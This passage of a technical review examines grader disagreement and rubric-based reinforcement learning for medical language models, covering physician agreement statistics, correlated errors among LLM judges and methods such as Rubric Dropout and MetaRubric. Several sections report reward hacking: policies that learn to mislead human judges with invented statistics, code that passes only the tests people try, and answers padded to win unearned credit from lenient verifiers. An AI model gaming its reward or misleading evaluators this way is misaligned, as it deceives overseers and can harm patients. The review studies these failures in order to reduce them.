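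The published figures allow a rough split of the 81.8% residual. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.1125, or about 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. Differences in physicians' strictness account for 2.4 points of this. About 60 points of the residual therefore come from physicians judging the same case differently, and about 22 from differences between cases that both physicians recognise. Disagreement is still the largest source of variance, and replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would barely reduce it.

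Most attempts failed to predict which cases physicians would disagree about. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference, and removing seven unusual physicians' votes lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 points. A model that used a numerical representation of each case's full text did no better than chance. Physicians tended to agree on very good and very bad responses and to split on those in between, but this is partly because the same votes were used to measure quality.

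Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, Borgohain and Mariathas could use labels that physicians had separately agreed on, which describe the kind of uncertainty in each conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
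| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The 95% confidence interval for genuine ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect remains possible. One plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty in the medicine itself, but each has to imagine the patient when the age or medical history is missing.

These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The reported comparison also doesn't adjust for the criteria in each group, so criteria that are harder to apply may account for part of the gap.

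Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much. Their data can't fully support this, because they cover only 34 criteria, most of which require a value judgement. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used much more specific criteria for physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. One criterion is whether a report states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. The experts reached a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.59 in *PRBench* and roughly 0.36 implied by the overall HealthBench figures.

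Narrow criteria make grading more reliable because the difficult judgement is made earlier, when the criteria are chosen. Almost any careful reader can check whether a report mentions the credit rating, but an expert still has to decide that the report should mention it. A high kappa among graders does not show that the expert's decision was right.

### From disagreement to error rates

Suppose every case has one right verdict, and two physicians each make mistakes independently with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

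2e(1 − e) = 0.225, so e ≈ 0.13

Each physician would then be wrong about 13% of the time. Both would be wrong in about 1.7% of cases, so when they agreed, they would be right almost 98% of the time. Their agreement would be a good standard for training.

But the calculation assumes that physicians do not share mistakes. Suppose that an outdated guideline misleads both physicians in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent in the rest. For them to still disagree in 22.5% of all cases, each would have to be wrong in about 15% of the remaining cases, or 23% overall. About 15% of their unanimous verdicts would then be wrong. Because the disagreement rate is the same in both situations, it can't be used to tell them apart. If each case has one right verdict, at least one physician must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so we can infer only that their average error rate is at least 11.25%.

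Kaul and Khurshid show how little agreement reveals about the accuracy of the model grader. They took the 5,105 HealthBench cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether a response was free of factual errors:

| Clinicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1 accepted | GPT-4.1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 3,175 | 221 |
| Split | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both rejected | 246 | 205 |

If GPT-4.1 were always right, the clinicians would be 78.5% accurate. If it were right only when both clinicians agreed with it, GPT-4.1 would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. The table is compatible with both. Even the second scenario is generous, because it assumes unanimous verdicts are always right.

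A more immediate concern about using this grader as a reward is its leniency. In the same counts, GPT-4.1 accepted 246 of the 451 responses that both clinicians rejected (55%), but rejected only 7% of those that both accepted. Its selection error on the responses on which the clinicians agreed is about 0.31, counting ties as half an error. Overall agreement obscures this leniency because most responses are acceptable.

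Doctors who consult the same guidelines are also likely to share mistakes. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional have direct support in a guideline or similar document. Studies suggest that clinicians follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Some departures from guidelines reflect outdated knowledge, but others may be sensible adjustments for particular patients that experts leave out when they write criteria.

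In one published case, an 87-year-old woman's heart drug, diltiazem, was causing swelling. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and the furosemide worsened her low potassium. Her doctor recognised this, replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions, followed guidelines and recommended increasing the furosemide. A rubric written from the same guidelines could reward this worse plan, and two graders who followed the rubric would agree perfectly. One case can't show how often this happens.

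*GAPS* and Kaul and Khurshid therefore propose opposite remedies. *GAPS* generates its criteria from guidelines, which makes their origin easier to check and mainly improves reliability. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to rely less on guidelines and more on treated patients' outcomes, which mainly improves validity.

### When experts disagree without making a mistake

The 13% estimate also assumes that every case has one right verdict. Physicians may disagree because the question omits something important, the evidence is unsettled, or they value different things. A reward should treat these situations differently.

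Two physicians may disagree about whether "yes" is an acceptable answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" because one pictures a healthy 30-year-old and the other pictures someone with kidney disease. Averaging their verdicts would give the answer a reward of 0.5, although it is safe for the first patient and dangerous for the second. The developer could add the missing facts to the question before training. If the aim is to teach the policy to handle incomplete questions, the criterion should reward it for asking about kidney disease or explaining how the answer depends on it.

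If trials conflict about whether a supplement shortens colds, a reward should favour an answer that describes the conflict over a confident answer in either direction. Where two treatments are equally defensible, it should accept both. Physicians disagreed no more about genuinely ambiguous questions than about clear ones, which suggests they can agree on criteria like these. The developer should apply these criteria only where the evidence is unsettled, or the policy will learn to sound unsure about settled questions, such as whether babies can have honey.

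Two doctors might agree that a brief chest pain has a one in 500 chance of being serious and still give different advice. One would send the patient to hospital, and the other would advise against it because of the cost, the anxiety and crowded emergency departments. OpenAI lists risk tolerance among the causes of disagreement in HealthBench. More medical evidence will not settle the two doctors' dispute, and a majority vote would let the choice of graders determine how cautious the model becomes. The reward could favour answers that state the risk and help the patient choose. If the developer wants a fixed threshold for emergencies, it should put that threshold in the rubric, where doctors and patients can challenge it.

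Developers often won't know which explanation applies. They can leave a disputed criterion out of the reward, so that it doesn't affect the advantages in a GRPO group. But then the policy learns nothing from that criterion, often on the borderline answers where guidance would be most useful.

Some disagreements also come from ordinary slips. The HealthBench data can't show how many, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

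### Fluent answers that mislead people

Even an expert who would recognise the right answer can miss a well-presented mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this more likely. They trained two 7B models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program.

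| Task | Reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of people's general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' output after training, but the models were barely more accurate. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the faulty reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

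These models are now old and small, and the reading judges had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues did not test how the effect varies with the judges' ability, so its size may be different for a physician with time to look up a dose. The mechanism still applies, because a reward based on approval favours any mistake that the approver tends to miss.

### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

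A model grader is not affected by fatigue or time pressure, but it may have learned the same falsehoods as the policy. If both models' training data describe a banned pesticide as approved, the grader will accept the claim and training will make the policy repeat it more often.

Using a more capable judge may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, which suggests choosing a judge from another company. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested judges on pairs of answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same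 provider.

Judges can also favour particular models. Wang and colleagues found that giving a judge more time to reason generally improved its agreement with experts but also increased its bias towards some models' answers, often those of OpenAI's o3.

Some of a judge's apparent errors may reflect problems with the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper decision models and found that both made errors on the same cases. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data could not separate these causes.

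### Panels, longer review and tools

A panel of experts can reduce errors that its members make independently. If three physicians each have an independent 13% chance of error, their majority verdict is wrong less than 5% of the time. In the earlier example, where an outdated guideline misleads everyone in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong about 15% of the time, and adding more physicians cannot bring this below 10%. A panel can also reveal the range of acceptable answers. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing each other's responses.

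Panels of models gain less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. This keeps the panel's verdicts from appearing more certain than they should, but it can't recover a right answer that every judge missed.

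Longer review can correct mistakes that people make when they have too little time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions, so careful readers could resolve questions that people often got wrong in three minutes. Nobody could review millions of training answers this way, so developers can instead reserve expert time for writing criteria and for auditing answers that earn high rewards, where a policy's ways of exploiting the reward are most likely to appear.

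Tools can help experts check more in that time. Models can criticise an answer, divide it into smaller steps, write test cases or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic model may also miss the same mistake as a judge model trained on similar data. A calculator or a current register of approved pesticides is more useful here, because it supplies information that does not depend on what either model learned.

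To assess validity, Kaul and Khurshid suggest testing whether models can predict the results of completed randomised trials. Developers could test experts' criteria similarly by checking whether the treatments those criteria reward did better in trials. This could catch some errors that a whole panel shares, but trials can't replace the panel because they mostly measure average effects and cover only some treatments.

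## Training models on expert-style criteria

An expert has to write the rubric for a question only once, and a model can then use it to grade thousands of answers. This makes rubrics attractive as rewards as well as tests. In most training experiments so far, though, language models have written the rubrics in the style of an expert, because paying experts to write one for every question is expensive when a training set has 20,000 questions.

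### How a rubric becomes a reward

Training follows the usual GRPO cycle, with a rubric score as the reward. As in HealthBench, criteria have positive or negative weights. A verifier, usually an LLM judge, decides which criteria each answer meets, and a program then combines these decisions into one number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives this formula:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / total of all absolute weights

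Suppose a doctor writes this rubric for the earlier question about fever in a child who weighs 10 kg:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the dose of paracetamol as 150 mg | +5 |
| Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor | +3 |
| Advises plenty of fluids | +2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 |

The absolute weights add up to 15. If the policy writes the five answers below, they earn these rewards and GRPO advantages:

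| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5/15 = 0.33 | −1.60 |
| Correct dose only | 10/15 = 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Meets all three positive criteria but recommends aspirin | 10/15 = 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Meets all three and avoids aspirin | 15/15 = 1.00 | +1.07 |
| The same, but adds that rubbing alcohol on the skin safely lowers a fever | 15/15 = 1.00 | +1.07 |

The empty answer gets a third of the marks because it does not recommend aspirin, but this makes no difference to GRPO. HealthBench's scoring, which divides the net points by the positive points alone, would give the five answers 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Those scores produce the same advantages because the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale.

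The last answer is a problem because alcohol can poison a child through the skin, but no criterion mentions this. The answer therefore gets full marks, and training makes the model more likely to give it. Even a perfect verifier would give it the same reward, because the fault is in the rubric.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained one 7B model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The researchers instructed both models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o mini was the verifier.

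The researchers tried the rubrics in two ways. One used a weighted sum, as in the formula above, except that pitfalls were worded as things the response avoids, such as "the response avoids misinformation", and had positive weights. In the other, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The second did best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score without a rubric, it raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The rubric's advantage was small when the verifier without a rubric could see the reference answer.

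A second experiment shows where the benefit comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Single score, verifier sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
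| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The researchers describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the score based on a reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points. Rubrics that a model writes without expert material apparently add little beyond what a reference answer provides. When the model had a reference answer to work from, its rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own, which helps developers who can't pay doctors to write thousands of them.

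Removing the pitfalls didn't change the model's score, which was 37.2% either way. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a problem. One published rubric concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, and its pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If that criterion had a positive weight, a literal verifier would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. One example can't show how common this problem is.

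The HealthBench results also depend on the grader. Gunjal and colleagues report using GPT-4o mini as the grader in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored higher on the test too.

### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Several of the same researchers investigated this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Both studies come from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers trained a 7B model on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using model-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They ran each experiment twice, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training.

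Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the policy gains credit for five equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects two of them, the share is 40%.

| Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected, medicine | New credits the panel rejected, science |
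|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% in medicine, 75.8% in science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training, about two thirds of what the policy was newly earning credit for was, in the panel's view, not in the answer. A developer who saw only the 82.9% might have considered GPT-4o mini good enough. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that the panel rejected also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

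Part of the rise may come from inconsistent verdicts by the verifier, which would be less worrying than the policy getting better at exploiting it. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits reflect real progress, so inconsistent verdicts make up a larger share of them.

Other results also point to exploitation. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to about 37.9% and then slipped to 36.0%, while the score from the verifier itself kept rising. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, also rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the run with the strong verifier reached 31.6%. Training with the weak verifier still improved the model, but more than half of the training was wasted or slightly harmful.

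The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. Examples from the fever question show how each works:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for the dose and the gap between doses. The answer gives only the dose.
- **Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a warning against aspirin. The answer recommends paracetamol, and the verifier infers the warning.
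- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29.4%).** The criterion asks for 150 mg. The answer says that the dose depends on weight.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, with nearly the same proportion of each type. A developer could reduce the first type by splitting compound criteria, whichever verifier they use.

The study also offers a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

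Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the general pattern in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately giving a judge biases, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of eight settings, the reward rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A strong verifier is not enough on its own. The Scale AI researchers compared the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model's on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

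The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To explain this, the researchers divided the rubrics' 12,956 criteria into two classes. A *presence-based* criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or heading. An *absence-based* criterion checks that the answer doesn't contain something undesirable, such as an invented eligibility rule. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

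The researchers argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid, because someone writing criteria can list what an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead. A policy can therefore earn more reward by adding material, as with the filler claims that factuality rewards failed to penalise. During training, the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

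A medical rubric from RubricHub shows how this can happen. The question asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints the rubric's 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors, and a third requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each. The rubric also includes a criterion for a brief, direct answer, but a policy can sacrifice it to satisfy the others. A parent asking this question would probably prefer a single sentence.

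The physician-written HealthBench rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not change the balance of a rubric and retrain, which would be the direct test. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which removing pitfall criteria made no difference. It suggests that adding more model-written warnings may not be enough.

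The judges without a rubric were biased too, because their prompt told them to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. It also based the correctness rating on the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long would score lower even if the same share of its claims were false. The researchers' own analysis suggests that this happened. For a given question, answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. More false claims can still harm a patient, but the lower rating doesn't show that the model's individual claims had become less reliable.

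The panel is not ground truth either, as the researchers state. No doctor compared the trained and untrained models' answers. Medical and science experts had labelled whether older models' answers met individual criteria, and the panel members' macro-F1 against those labels was 79.4–81.3%. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3% in medicine, only about four points below GPT-OSS-120B. The gap between the two verifiers is much larger when the panel is the standard, so some of the strong verifier's advantage may come from sharing the panel's grading tendencies. Each configuration also had only one training run.

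### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues, most of them also at Scale AI, try to make a verifier's mistakes harder to exploit. At each training step, they remove a random share of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. They score all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. One leads because of a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, the first answer loses its whole lead half of the time, but the second does so only one time in 16. An answer that uses a trick to satisfy one criterion is therefore rewarded less reliably than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of how it works.

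They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
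|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peaks and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a model that scored ten points higher than the best dropout run's late average. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

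The medical gains are also doubtful. The largest, 3.0 points, came from a 4B model with half the criteria removed. Yang and colleagues ran that setting twice and got averages of 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so the second run showed no gain. The ResearchQA results are more convincing, with improvements of 2.1 to 7.0 points at every model size and both dropout rates.

In a variant called block dropout, the program removes criteria with similar wording together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to half. The published gains over ordinary dropout range from 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the setting with two runs, and block dropout did 1.1 points worse in the other pair of runs there.

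Neither version fills gaps in the rubric. If no criterion mentions rubbing alcohol, randomly removing criteria will not penalise the answer that recommends it.

### ConRub-Med

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, Ant Group and Zhejiang University, changes both the rubric and how the verifier scores it. Three language models write criteria independently, and another model keeps only those that all three proposed. This removes odd criteria that only one model proposed, but it can also remove good ones.

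Two medical experts reviewed rubrics for 17 questions without knowing which method had produced them. Of the criteria on which models agreed, both experts rated 99.3% as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the criteria from a single model. They found almost all the criteria from both methods medically valid, so agreement between models mainly improved relevance.

The verifier then gives each criterion +1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the content is missing and −1 if it is wrong. The reward is the average of these scores, with a penalty for very long answers. Suppose a fever rubric lists the dose, the warning signs and fluids. One answer gets the dose wrong and the other two right, while a second gives only the correct dose. Ordinary scoring gives them 0.67 and 0.33, so the answer with the wrong dose ranks higher. The new scoring gives both 0.33, which is an improvement,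 though a doctor would prefer the second answer.

Zhu and colleagues also add two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness. If the verifier marks the correctness criterion as wrong because of the false claim about rubbing alcohol, a rubric with 12 criteria gives a score of (11 − 1) / 12, or 0.83, instead of 1.

The last change applies when all eight answers to a question get the same reward. A judge then compares the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and training uses the judge's preference only if it is the same both times.

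| Training of a 4B model | HealthBench-Hard | Average of six medical tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from one model | 23.6–26.0 | 47.5–48.9 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Rubrics all three models agreed on | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| The same, with the three-way scoring | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| The same, with tied answers compared | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

The score on HealthBench-Hard rose a great deal, but that test uses rubrics, as the training did. The other five medical tests have fixed answers, and their average rose only from 53.9 to 54.3. So the model learned to write answers that meet physicians' criteria, but there is little sign that it learned more medicine.

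The last column measures how well a model follows precise instructions. Comparing tied answers appears to add 30 points there, but it affected only 90 groups of answers, or about 0.6% of those in training. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, and much of the difference seems more likely to come from variation between runs.

### MetaRubric

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) start from a verifier error they call *vacuous credit*, in which the verifier marks a criterion as met although the required content is completely missing. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier still marks the criterion as met.

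To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a verifier had judged correct and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had accepted the original answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the two verifiers still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of those cases, respectively. Their decisions therefore depended surprisingly little on whether the required content was present.

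MetaRubric makes the verifier give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion:

- **satisfaction**, for whether the answer meets the requirement;
- **coverage**, for whether the required content is present;
- **support**, for whether the evidence backs it.

The answer receives the lowest of the three scores. If the stent answer gets 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, it receives 0.1. A separate score measures how well all the answer's claims are supported and caps the total, so a false claim about rubbing alcohol could lower the reward even if no criterion mentions it. Both safeguards depend on the verifier detecting the problem. As a partial check, a small second model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy receives a higher reward when the second model answers correctly.

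The rubric also changes during training. MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if the verifier's decisions then agree more closely with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the meaning has not changed.

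Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and three related training algorithms. The next table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, and the accuracy part of the HealthBench-Hard score.

| Model and test | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
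| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

The paper emphasises gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO on PubMedQA. Compared with the best other algorithm, the gains are only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and on HealthBench-Hard they range from −0.3 to 0.7. The other algorithms change how training uses the rewards but don't address vacuous credit, so most of the improvement over GRPO may not come from fixing the verifier or the rubric. As with Rubric Dropout and ConRub-Med, the results come from the researchers who designed the method, and they trained each configuration only once.

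Removing the coverage and support checks lowered the 4B model's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Changing the rubric therefore seems to matter more than stricter grading. But when Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the finished rubric, it scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that the revisions help because they track the policy's mistakes as those mistakes change. If so, a developer could not simply reuse the improved rubric for the next model.
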